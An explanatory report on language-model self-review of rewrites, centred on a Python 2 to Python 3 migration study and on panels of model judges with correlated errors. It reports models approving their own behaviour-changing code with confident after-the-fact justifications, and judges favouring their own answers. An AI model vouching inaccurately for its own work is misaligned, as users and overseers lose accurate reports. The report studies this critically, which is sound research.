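# Voting, step-by-step reasoning and tools as remedies for unreliable self-review by language models

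## Semantic drift, self-review and the three proposed remedies

People often use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, to translate documents, shorten reports and move old software to newer programming languages. These rewrites should preserve the meaning of the text or the behaviour of the program. Semantic drift is a change in that meaning or behaviour introduced during the rewrite.

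Self-review means asking the model that produced an output whether the output is correct. It is the cheapest safeguard, since it takes only one more request and no human expert, but it is unreliable. *Articulate but Wrong* (Reddy, Lolla and Sanku, 2026), a study of software migration, found models approving their own altered code. It proposed three stronger kinds of review but did not test them: a vote among several models, step-by-step reasoning, and the use of tools. Most of the evidence on these remedies therefore comes from related tasks. Much of it concerns program code, because a computer can check whether a program's behaviour has changed, and no comparable check exists for the meaning of a paragraph.

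### A division with two answers

The expression 5/2 gives 2 in Python 2 and 2.5 in Python 3, and nothing crashes. Zadka and van Rossum (2001) proposed this change in *PEP 238*. Python's official documentation on *PEP 238* distinguishes "true division", in which 3/2 is 1.5, from "floor division", which rounds the result down to a whole number. When both numbers are integers, the / operator normally performs floor division in Python 2 but true division in Python 3. Because the change could break existing programs, the developers phased it in from version 2.2 and completed it only in Python 3.0.

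Compiling does not reveal the difference, because it checks whether the program is well formed, and 5/2 is well formed in both versions. Running the program exposes a fault only when an operation is impossible, such as a call to a function that no longer exists. Dividing five by two is possible, so the new program finishes and returns a plausible number. A person would have to know that the old answer was 2 to notice anything wrong.

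Even a test that compares answers can miss the change. For 4/2, Python 2 gives the integer 2 and Python 3 gives the decimal number 2.0, which Python treats as equal. The program may fail much later, for instance when it uses the result as a list position, which Python 3 does not allow for a decimal number. A partial fix can also cause drift. Cutting off the decimals restores the answer 2 for 5/2, but it gives −2 for −5/2, where Python 2 gave −3.

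A behavioural oracle, a mechanical check that runs a program and compares its results with the required ones, can catch such cases. The required results often come from a reference program that researchers know behaves as required; in a migration, the old code can serve as the reference. Reddy and colleagues' oracle compared the type of each result as well as its value, so that 2.0 did not pass for 2. An oracle covers only the inputs that someone chose to run, and it needs a trustworthy statement of what the program should return. Without such a statement, establishing that a migration is correct takes expensive human review, which is why it is tempting to ask a model instead.

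### Two kinds of reviewing error

A false acceptance occurs when a reviewer approves a wrong output, and a false rejection occurs when it rejects a correct one. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer approves, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects.

Neither rate means much alone. A reviewer that rejects everything has a false acceptance rate of zero but is useless. Overall accuracy can also mislead. If one output in ten has drifted, a reviewer that approves everything is right 90% of the time.

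In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had eight open models check their own answers to mathematics, science and common-sense questions, inside a loop that sent rejected answers back for correction. Across all the checks, the models rejected 75.7% of the wrong answers (a false acceptance rate of 24.3%) and approved 74.9% of the right ones (a false rejection rate of 25.1%).

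As an illustration, if the same rates held for 1,000 migrated functions, 100 of which had drifted, the reviewer would approve about 24 drifted functions and reject about 226 sound ones. About three in four rejections would be false alarms. On later passes, the models flagged more of the wrong answers, which would look like steady improvement if measured alone, but they also left fewer of the right ones alone. Overall accuracy stayed between 70% and 87%.

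False rejections do more than waste time when each one triggers a rewrite. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, sets out the arithmetic:

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × R − A × H

Here A is the share of answers that start out right, R is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and H is the share of right answers that revision breaks. If 90% of the answers start out right, repairing 30% of the wrong ones gains 3 points, and breaking 4% of the right ones loses 3.6.

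To measure any of this, researchers must know which outputs are wrong. They can run an oracle, or they can plant errors so that they know what a reviewer should find. Planted errors make clean experiments, but a reviewer may score quite differently on them than on mistakes that models make unprompted.

### The early findings and what has changed

Doubts about self-review go back at least to *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which models answered a question, criticised the answer and tried again with no outside information. On a sample of 200 grade-school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds. It rose to 97.5% when the researchers used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop, and they attributed earlier reports of successful self-correction to that kind of help. In *LLM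 Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) reported that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 favoured their own news summaries over those by other models and by people. Later work has qualified both findings without overturning either. Zhang tested 29 open models and found that an unaided second attempt lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 settings for reading comprehension, but in only 10 of 28 for mathematics and 9 of 26 for causal inference, and some of the remaining settings showed large gains. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions with checkable answers and found that strong models mostly prefer their own answers because those answers are better. But when a strong model's own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, it tended to stick with its own more often than a weak model did. Newer models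 still show the preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, rank eight medical answers at a time. Every model placed its own answers higher than the outside judges placed them, by 1.22 positions on average.

### What each remedy should add

**Voting** should bring in reviewers with different blind spots. A panel of models judges the same item, and a rule, often a simple majority, combines their verdicts. If three models each independently approve one in five drifted outputs, a majority vote approves about one in ten. The gain is smaller if their errors are correlated, meaning that the models tend to be wrong on the same items.

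It is not obvious that a model is the wrong reviewer for its own output. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. Across 14 models without built-in reasoning, the rate of successful correction was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own reply. A self-review that runs as a separate request should avoid much of this handicap, because it already presents the output as outside material. The handicap also explains only part of the problem. When Tsui showed models their own natural errors as if they came from a user, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them.

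Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They compared how strongly a judge favours its own wrong answer with how strongly it favours another model's wrong answer to the same question. Only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this baseline. Most of the rest looks like uncertainty, since a judge that could not solve a problem also struggles to recognise a bad solution, whoever wrote it. This suggests that a new reviewer helps mainly if it has knowledge that the original model lacks.

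**Reasoning** should make the reviewer work through the problem before it decides. A reviewer that writes out what 5/2 gives in Python 2, then what it gives in Python 3, can compare the two results when it decides, but it gains no new information. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods that improve models through written feedback, states that when an error comes from a gap in the model's knowledge, the model's own critique cannot supply the missing knowledge. A reviewer with a false belief about Python 2 can reason carefully from that belief and still reach the wrong verdict.

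**Tools** should add facts from outside the model. If the reviewer runs the new code, the interpreter prints 2.5 regardless of what the model predicts. An earlier survey, *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2024), groups compiler results with feedback from other models as external signals. They differ for detecting drift, because the interpreter's output records what the program did, while another model's verdict is one more judgement. Tool use still falls short of a behavioural oracle because the model chooses which inputs to try and decides what the results mean. It also needs the old answer, 2, either from a working copy of Python 2 or from memory.

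### Verdict first or reasons first

A reviewer can state its decision and then explain it (verdict-first review), or work through the case in writing and then decide (reason-first review, also called chain-of-thought review).

The order matters because most language models write from left to right, and each new word depends on the words before it, so an explanation written after the verdict cannot change it. A model that reviews the 5/2 code and gives its verdict first writes "yes" or "no" before it has written anything about how either version of Python divides. In that respect it is close to a model that gives only a verdict, so experiments on bare verdicts are relevant to it.

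Chen and colleagues counted how often judges chose their own wrong answer over a correct rival, first with a bare verdict and then with step-by-step reasoning before the verdict. With bare verdicts, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer in 86% of these cases on a set of mathematics problems. Reasoning first lowered the rate across the models they tested. Roytburg and colleagues then repeated the comparison against their baseline and found the benefit inconsistent, with Qwen models tending to show more self-preference after reasoning. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested the effect of telling judges to drop their explanations and give only a decision. Most became less consistent, though on hard comparisons a few of the strongest held steady or improved slightly. Consistency does not guarantee correctness, since a judge can repeat the same mistake every time.

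*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) tested the two orders directly and found mixed results. Models checked factual claims and gave the verdict either before or after the justification. Putting the justification first raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 69.7% to 72.5% but lowered that of Qwen3-8B from 89.5% to 88.0%. Both models are small, the differences are slight, and simple fact-checking may require little reasoning. Comparing two programs usually takes more steps, so the result is weak evidence about drift in code.

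Thinking models complicate the distinction because they are trained to produce a long internal chain of reasoning before they answer, even when the prompt does not ask for one. If a prompt tells such a model to open with "yes" or "no", the visible reply is verdict-first, but the model has already reasoned. To tell which kind of review a study tested, a reader therefore needs to know whether the model was thinking as well as how the prompt was worded. Tsui tested Qwen3-32B, which can run with thinking on or off, on problems with an error planted in the model's own reply. The model reached the right answer 4.5% of the time with thinking off and 89.4% with thinking on. Adding the single word "Wait" after the error raised the thinking-off figure to 79.3%.

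## A study of Python 2 to Python 3 migration: models that approve their own changed code

Reddy and colleagues tested whether a model that has just migrated code can recognise when it has changed what the code does. They had 11 models rewrite 60 short pieces of Python 2 for Python 3, checked every result with a behavioural oracle, and then asked each model whether its own rewrites had kept the old behaviour. The researchers work at Amazon Web Services but ran the study independently of the company.

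### Snippets, models and prompts

Each snippet is at most ten lines long and defines one function, with fixed inputs and required outputs. The snippets fall into three groups of 20.

- **Semantic traps** are old idioms whose obvious modern version can quietly behave differently. The published counts imply that 11 of them concern numbers, such as integer division or the average of several whole numbers. Another seven concern functions such as map and zip, which return a list in Python 2 but an object that produces its items on demand in Python 3. The last two concern changes to the types that Python uses for numbers and text.
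- **Syntactic traps** use features that Python 3 removed, renamed or moved, where the right replacement is clear.
- **Controls** need no modernisation at all. They add two numbers, find a maximum or put text into capitals, and they run identically in both versions. A failure here means that something went wrong for no good reason, either in the model or in the experiment.

The models came from seven families and ranged in price from 5 cents to $10 per million output tokens (words or parts of words). Reddy and colleagues reached them through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. They gave every model every snippet under three prompts, for a total of 1,980 migrations: a direct instruction to preserve behaviour, a very short one, and one that stressed that other programs depended on the code. They capped each reply at 700 tokens and used a small program, the extractor,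 to pick out the rewritten function.

For the self-review, the researchers sent the old snippet and the new code to the same model in a separate request and asked it to answer YES or NO on whether the two behaved the same. The request did not mention that the model had written the new code.

### Where the behaviour changed

The models changed the behaviour of the semantic traps in 262 of 660 attempts, or 39.7%. The rate was 12.7% for the syntactic traps and 7.0% for the controls. Most of the changes were in the numeric traps, where behaviour changed in 57% of attempts, compared with 21% for the traps about lists and 9% for the two about types.

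Better instructions did not solve the problem. On a small set of numeric snippets, at least eight of the 11 models failed under every prompt. The prompt stressing that other programs relied on the code had the highest overall drift rate, at about 32%, compared with 19% for the direct instruction and 24% for the short one. Reddy and colleagues suggest that this prompt encouraged more elaborate rewrites, which changed more.

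The reported margin of error for the 39.7% is 3.7 percentage points, but that treats the 660 attempts as independent. There were only 20 snippets, and most of the models failed on the same ones, so another 20 traps could produce a noticeably different rate. The gap between traps and controls is wide enough to hold up despite this, but the exact figure describes only these snippets and doesn't estimate how often migrations go wrong in practice.

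### Is 2.0 a wrong answer?

The drift rate also depends on how the oracle compares results. Reddy and colleagues used strict equality, which compares types as well as values, so they counted it as drift when the result of 4/2 changed from 2 to 2.0. When they repeated the analysis with Python's ordinary equality test, ==, roughly 86 of the 262 drift cases no longer counted, and drift on the semantic traps fell to about 26.7%.

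They mistakenly describe those cases as ones in which 5/2 used to give 2 and now gives 2.5. The looser test would catch that change too, because 2 == 2.5 is false. It misses cases like 4/2, where every input in the test divides evenly and only the type of the result differs.

Whether these are real errors depends on how the result is used. The difference matters to a program that checks for an integer or writes the value to a data file, but not to many other programs. The proposal in Python's documentation that introduced the new division had a long-term aim of making the integer 1 and the decimal 1.0 behave the same in all numeric contexts. A programmer who shares that aim could call 2.0 the correct modern answer. Strict equality seems the fairer standard here because the models were told to preserve behaviour, but for a reader who disagrees, the drift rate is about 27%.

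The same doubt applies to the reviews. A model that treats 2 and 2.0 as the same number might approve the change in good faith, and Reddy and colleagues do not report how many approvals were of this kind. The totals do not settle the question, because about 86 cases differed only in type, enough to account for all 83 approvals of drifted code. However, in two of the three quoted reviews, the model claims that division works the same way in both versions, which suggests a more basic mistake.

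### What the models approved

The models approved 83 of the 262 drifted outputs, a false acceptance rate of 31.7%. Numeric traps accounted for 75 of the 83. The models approved 36% of the drifted numeric outputs and 16% of those involving lists, and they caught all six involving types.

The average hides very large differences between models. Reddy and colleagues labelled the models M1 to M11 and published percentages for each, which convert to these counts.

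| Model | Drifted outputs on 60 semantic-trap attempts | Drifted outputs it approved | Failures on 60 control attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| M2 | 35 | 27 | 0 |
| M3 | 15 | 0 | 3 |
| M4 | 22 | 18 | 0 |
| M5 | 39 | 0 | 23 |
| M6 | 34 | 7 | 2 |
| M7 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| M8 | 23 | 6 | 0 |
| M9 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| M10 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| M11 | 29 | 0 | 17 |
| All | 262 | 83 | 46 |

M1, M2 and M4 approved 70 of their 82 drifted outputs, while the other eight models approved 13 of 180. A model's skill at migration does not predict its skill as a reviewer. M4 and M7 each drifted 22 times, but M4 approved 18 of those outputs and M7 approved none.

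Someone who relies on self-review mostly wants to know how much of the approved code is wrong. On the semantic traps, the models produced 398 good outputs and approved 83 wrong ones. If they also approved every good output, 17% of the 481 approved outputs were wrong. This is the best case, because rejecting any good outputs would raise the share of errors among those approved. Without review, 40% of the outputs were wrong, so self-review could remove more than half of the errors and still leave changed behaviour in at least one in six approved outputs.

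Review by the worst models achieves very little. M1 approved all its drifted code, so at least 42% of what it approved was wrong, the same share as with no review. For M2, the share was at least 52%. These snippets are meant to cause mistakes, and ordinary code contains fewer like them. If one function in ten drifted and the overall false acceptance rate stayed the same, at least 3.4% of the approved functions would be wrong. In a migration of 10,000 functions, the models would approve more than 300 silent changes.

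### The quoted reviews

Reddy and colleagues emphasise that some models explained the difference between Python 2 and Python 3 that broke their code, yet still approved the code. They quote three reviews, all by M1 and all about integer division.

One review correctly describes how Python 2 divides, then wrongly claims that Python 3 does the same. Another correctly says that Python 2 performs integer division on whole numbers and Python 3 does not, but then argues that the behaviour is unchanged because both programs use the same operator. The behaviour changed because the operator stayed the same. The last review asserts that division works the same way in both versions.

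So only one of the three recognises that the two languages differ. Reddy and colleagues credit the first review with stating the rule for both versions, but the review gets Python 3 wrong. They also write that several models behaved this way, but every example they print comes from one model. The striking case is real, but only one printed review supports it.

All three reviews give their verdict, YES, before the explanation, so the explanations could not affect the decisions. The explanations look like attempts to justify a YES already given. They also contradict each other, since the same model wrote in one review that Python 3 divides differently from Python 2 and in the other two that it does not.

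Given that contradiction, M1 could evidently produce the relevant fact at least some of the time. It might have reached the right verdict if it had written the fact down first, or it might have written the false version first and still gone wrong. The study cannot distinguish between these possibilities, so it provides little evidence about reason-first review. It does show that a fluent explanation after the verdict is no reason to trust the verdict.

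Reddy and colleagues also describe the approvals as highly confident. The reviews sound confident, but the study reports no measure of confidence, such as the probability a model assigned to YES.

### Failures on code that needed no change

The 7.0% failure rate on the controls is odd, because a capable model seems unlikely to change the behaviour of a function that adds two numbers. But M5 and M11 account for 40 of the 46 failures in the table. M5 failed on 38% of the controls and M11 on 28%, while the other nine models together failed on about 1%.

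One explanation is that the oracle received broken code. When Reddy and colleagues used a simpler extractor, which looked only for code inside the usual formatting marks, the apparent failure rate on the controls was about 23%, because the extractor mishandled replies that mixed code with explanation. Their improved extractor lowered the rate to 7.0%, and some of the remaining failures may have a similar cause.

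The 700-token limit may be another cause. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, a guide for developers, Gemini 2.5 Pro thinks before it answers by default, and users cannot turn this off. OpenRouter counts thinking as output, according to its *Reasoning Tokens*. A thinking model could use most of its 700 tokens before it wrote any code, then run out halfway through the function. On Google's developer forum, JensRoland described this pattern in *Gemini 2.5 API bug*. Under a low limit the model returned no usable reply, and under a slightly higher one its reply broke off after a few tokens. Jongmin_Oh, in *How to Reduce Thought Reasoning in Gemini 2.5 Pro*, complained of empty replies that users still had to pay for.

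Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the 11 models and may well be M5. Reddy and colleagues say they assigned the labels by sorting the models' identifiers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro would come fifth alphabetically. But the identification is uncertain, because the drift rate they quote for the cheapest model does not fit that model's place in the same order. Thinking would not explain M11's result. M11 would be Qwen2.5 Coder 32B, which does not produce a long chain of reasoning before answering. Poor extraction seems a more likely explanation.

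If M5's code was often cut short, its perfect record as a reviewer means much less, because a reviewer can reject a function that stops in the middle without knowing anything about Python 2. Reddy and colleagues contrast M5, which drifted most and caught everything, with M1, which drifted less and caught nothing, to show that writing and reviewing are separate skills. M4 and M7 are safer evidence for this, since neither failed on any control.

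As a rough check, leaving out M5 and M11 lowers drift on the semantic traps from 40% to 36% and failures on the controls from 7% to 1%, so the main contrast remains. The false acceptance rate rises from 32% to 43%, because the two models contributed 68 drifted outputs and approved none of them. If many of those outputs were just broken code, the 32% figure makes self-review look better than it was.

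The released archive contains the raw replies and each call's token count, so anyone should be able to check whether the failed controls stopped at the token limit or contained a complete function that the extractor missed.

### Perfect scores without a false rejection rate

The paper's text reports five models with a false acceptance rate of essentially zero, but its table shows six. Such a rate does not by itself show that a model reviews code well, because a model that answers NO to everything would also achieve it.

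To rule this out, a reader needs the false rejection rate. Reddy and colleagues promise an analysis of specificity, the share of good outputs that the reviewer approves, but they never report it. For example, M10 produced nine drifted outputs on the semantic traps and caught all nine. That makes it an excellent reviewer only if it also approved most of its 51 good outputs, because a model that rejected every output would have caught all nine too.

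The small samples add to the uncertainty. If M10 really approved one drifted output in four, it would still catch nine in a row about 7.5% of the time, assuming the cases were independent. Six models approved no drifted outputs, and it would not be surprising if one or two of them had been lucky.

Here too, the missing figures can probably be calculated from the archive, which holds the replies to 1,979 self-review requests, nearly one for every migration. Until someone does this, it remains unknown whether M3, M7, M9 and M10 were reliable reviewers, though M1, M2 and M4 were clearly unsafe.

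### Other numbers that do not fit

Reddy and colleagues say that drift on the semantic traps ranged from 5.6% to 46.7% across models, but their table shows 15.0% to 65.0%. Each model made 60 attempts on these traps, and no whole number of failures out of 60 gives 5.6%. Ten failures out of 180 would, which suggests that the first range covers all three groups of snippets.

This matters for the paper's claim that drift does not decline with price or capability. The evidence for that claim is a comparison between the cheapest model, at 5.6%, and one of the most expensive, at 22.8%. The second figure does not fit 60 attempts either, but it matches 41 failures out of 180, so the comparison probably includes failures on the controls and the syntactic traps. A token limit that cut off expensive thinking models would distort it further. The claim may be true, but these two numbers do not establish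 it.

The rates for the three prompts are also inconsistent with the rest. They average 25%, while the rates for the three groups of snippets average 19.8%. The averages should match, because both sets should cover the same 1,980 outputs, each divided equally. The figures may come from different versions of the analysis. The prompt with the highest drift rate also most often led models to surround their code with explanation, so problems extracting the code could account for part of its poor result.

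None of this undermines the main count, because the percentages for individual models convert to whole numbers that add up to exactly 262 drifted outputs and 83 approvals.

The age of the models is a more serious limit on how well the study's findings apply to current practice. Several of them, including Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, date from 2024, and most of the group was old by late 2026. Anthropic's account of its own large migrations describes engineers using Fable, a far more recent model, for key steps, with test suites as a "built-in referee". The account does not show whether a newer model would approve its own drifted code if nobody ran the tests, but it suggests that people who migrate code on a large scale prefer to run tests rather than rely on the model's approval.

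### What the study left untested

Reddy and colleagues tested only a single model judging its own output, without tools or special instructions to reason. They leave voting, chain-of-thought review and tools as open questions. They call their result a floor, meaning that plain self-review is not enough and stronger forms might do better. They also caution that other programming languages remain untested and that longer programs may have different drift rates.

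Gemini 2.5 Pro does not fit this distinction cleanly. It thinks before it answers, so its YES or NO would have followed some internal reasoning even though the prompt did not ask for any. If it is M5, it approved none of its drifted code, but this is not usable evidence that reasoning helps, because truncated code or blanket rejection would produce the same score.

For every pair of models, Reddy and colleagues compared how often each model drifted on each snippet, which may seem relevant to voting. The average correlation was 0.52, where 1 means that two models had the most trouble with exactly the same snippets and 0 means no relationship. The highest correlation for any pair was 0.94. If the calculation covered all 60 snippets, part of the agreement arises because every model rarely drifts on addition.

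More importantly, this correlation concerns errors in writing code, while the value of a panel of reviewers depends on whether models make the same errors in judging it. Most models drifted on the hardest numeric snippets, so choosing the most common rewrite would probably fail there. But some of those models rejected all their own drifted code when they reviewed it, while others approved nearly everything. A vote among reviewers might therefore catch errors that a vote among writers would miss. The study cannot show whether it would, because each model reviewed only its own output.

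The experiment would be cheap to extend because rerunning all of it would cost about $3.40 in model usage, and the archive already contains the 262 drifted outputs along with the good ones. A researcher could ask every model to judge every output, once with the verdict first and once with the reasons first, and compare the error rates.

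## Nine models judging together: how shared errors limit a vote

Each model in the migration study reviewed only its own code, so the case for a panel has to rest on theory and on results from panels that judged other things. The theory goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which concerns voters choosing between a right answer and a wrong one. If every voter is right more than half the time and they make their mistakes independently, a majority is more accurate than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows.

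Both conditions matter for reviewing code. If voters are usually wrong, taking a majority vote makes the result worse. In the migration study, M1, M2 and M4 approved 100%, 77% and 82% of their own drifted outputs. If they approved other models' drift at the same rates and erred independently, a majority of the three would approve 96% of it.

Reviewers are independent when one reviewer's mistake on an item doesn't change the chance that another gets the same item wrong. Two models that learned the same error about integer division, perhaps from similar training text, are not independent.

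### Three reviewers who each miss 31.7%

Suppose that three reviewers each approve 31.7% of drifted outputs, the overall rate that Reddy and colleagues measured. Under a majority rule, the panel approves a drifted output when at least two reviewers miss the change. If their errors are independent, this happens 23.8% of the time (3 × 0.317² × 0.683 + 0.317³). With nine such reviewers, the rate would be 12.1%.

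A stricter rule lets any one reviewer veto an output. Drift then gets through only if all three reviewers miss it, which happens 0.317³ = 3.2% of the time if their errors are independent. But if they always miss the same items, three reviewers catch no more than one would, and 31.7% of the drift gets through under any voting rule.

The veto also rejects more good outputs than a majority vote does. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of good outputs, again independently, the veto rejects 27.1% of them, while a majority rejects only 2.8%. If 100 of 1,000 migrated functions had drifted, the veto would let about 3 of them through and send back 244 good functions, while a majority would let 24 through and send back 25.

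Real reviewers fall somewhere between independent and identical. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim, which applies equally to two reviewers approving the same drift. If they miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the drifted items, the share that both miss is

p₁ × p₂ + r × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) × p₂ × (1 − p₂))

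Here r is the correlation between two reviewers' misses. It is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when they are identical. Two reviewers that each miss 31.7% of the drift would both miss 10.0% of it if their misses were independent, and 18.5% if r were 0.39, a realistic value for current models.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that, with three or more reviewers, the correlation between pairs is no longer enough to determine how much drift a panel approves. With the same 31.7% approval rate for each reviewer and the same correlation of 0.39, a three-member panel in which any member can veto could approve from 5% to 18% of drifted functions, and a majority vote could approve from 18% to 45%. The 45% rate, which is worse than a single reviewer's, would occur if no drifted function got past exactly one reviewer and most of those that got past any reviewer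 got past exactly two.

The middle column below uses the beta-binomial, a common statistical model that assumes some items are harder than others for all three reviewers.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.39 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifted outputs that a majority approves | 23.8% | 29.6% | 31.7% |
| Drifted outputs that get past a veto | 3.2% | 12.9% | 31.7% |
| Good outputs that a majority rejects | 2.8% | 8.1% | 10.0% |
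| Good outputs that a veto rejects | 27.1% | 19.2% | 10.0% |

At this correlation, a majority vote is barely better than one reviewer. A veto still stops more than half of the drift that one reviewer would miss, but nearly doubles the false alarms.

### Effective votes

A single number can express how much a panel loses to shared errors:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. The formula comes from survey statistics, where people from the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers, so a thousand interviews may be worth only a few hundred independent ones. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 have 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation hardly helps, because the number of effective votes cannot exceed 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6.

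This correlation comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which uses the same definition. Kohli scored each judge as right or wrong on every item and averaged the correlations over all 36 pairs of judges. The average was 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes. A different calculation, which does not assume that all pairs are about equally correlated, gave 2.16. Panels of five judges average 1.96 effective votes, which is most of the total for nine.

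### The nine-judge study

Kohli's panel consisted of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The seven companies that made these models have since released stronger ones.

The judges worked on natural language inference, the task of deciding how one statement relates to another. In the MNLI and SNLI datasets, a judge reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the better of two explanations for a situation. Kohli drew 1,000 items from each dataset, in equal parts from those where people agree most, moderately and least. Each item has labels from 100 people, and the most common label counts as correct. The judges gave answers without explanations.

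To estimate how well independent judges would do, Kohli recorded how often each judge gave each kind of wrong answer on easy, medium and hard items. Kohli then used those rates to simulate each judge's vote separately, 10,000 times per item, and counted the majorities. Kohli also ran the panel on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two chatbot replies.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
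|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy expected from independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Actual accuracy of the panel | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

The panel scored 7 to 22 percentage points lower than it would have if its members' errors were independent. It beat its best member only on MNLI, by 0.2 points, which is within the noise.

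Voting is limited because the judges share errors. On MNLI, all nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect all nine to be wrong on fewer than one. A majority vote can correct a mistake that only two or three judges make, but it cannot correct those 51.

Comparing the panel with its best judge slightly understates the value of voting, because identifying the best judge requires a set of correct answers. On MNLI the judges' individual accuracies ranged from 64% to 72% and averaged 67.5%, so the vote was 4.5 points more accurate than a randomly picked judge would be on average. Voting protects against choosing a bad judge, which is a smaller benefit than the jury theorem implies.

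The 94% also overstates what any real panel could reach on MNLI. Where people disagree, the "correct" label may have won narrowly, so a judge that chose the runner-up has made only a minor mistake. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 came from the third on which people disagreed most, and 22 had an official answer with less than half of the human labels. But ambiguity is only part of the explanation, because the panel still had just 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

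Kohli repeated the MNLI test with a reworded prompt, with the answer options in reverse order and with more randomness in the judges' replies. Effective votes stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. Reasoning therefore does not necessarily make reviewers more independent, though the drop in accuracy on such ambiguous items is weak evidence about whether reasoning helps with a technical question.

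### Different companies, similar mistakes

Choosing judges from different companies did little to prevent shared errors in Kohli's panel. Pairs from the same company were on average only 0.05 more correlated than other pairs. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven companies lowered the number of effective votes to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

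Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found similar overlap on a much larger scale. They compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and on ratings of job applicants' CVs. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% of the time on the other, where it would give 13%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. In one case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed.

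The link with accuracy is awkward for anyone assembling a panel. Weak models dilute the vote, while strong ones increasingly repeat one another's mistakes.

Gorbett and colleagues measured how much using different models helps catch false claims. They studied 15 open models on five sets of true and false statements, reading each model's judgement from its internal activity and its written answers. With one method of reading the internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. The choice of models mattered far more than whether they came from different families, since the share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs.

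Their formula shows why the gain is so small. For two reviewers who each miss 31.7% of drift, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce the share of drift that both approve from 17.8% to 15.7%. Replacing one of them with a reviewer that misses 10% would cut that share to about 8%, even if the correlation stayed at 0.36.

### Smarter ways of counting

A plain majority counts every judge's vote equally, so a better rule might recover some of the loss. Kohli tried giving more weight to more accurate judges, and also tried a standard statistical method that estimates each judge's reliability from the votes alone. Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap to independent voting across the four datasets. A rule that gave less weight to judges with overlapping errors closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%. Kohli concludes that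 no weighting scheme can get a third independent opinion from about 2.2 effective votes.

That conclusion is too broad, because the effective-vote formula describes how well an average of the votes works, and a rule can use more than the average. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an extreme example in which each judge says yes half the time whatever the truth is, so no single vote carries any information. But the judges all vote the same way on faulty items and scatter on sound ones. With enough judges, the amount of agreement identifies the faulty items almost perfectly, although a weighted vote would do no better than chance.

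Their practical method adds a term for each pair of judges to the usual weights, so agreement between two judges counts for more or less depending on whether they tend to agree on good items or on bad ones. The method learns these patterns from the votes, without correct answers. Compared with a plain majority vote of six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, it raised accuracy from 80% to 90% at deciding whether a passage answers a question, and from 69% to 79% at recognising toxic comments.

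The remaining task is the closest to semantic drift in text. The judges had to tell correct news summaries from ones with planted factual errors, and about half the summaries were correct. A plain majority vote was right 60% of the time and the new method 68%. The new method is still a poor safeguard, because it misjudges about a third of the summaries.

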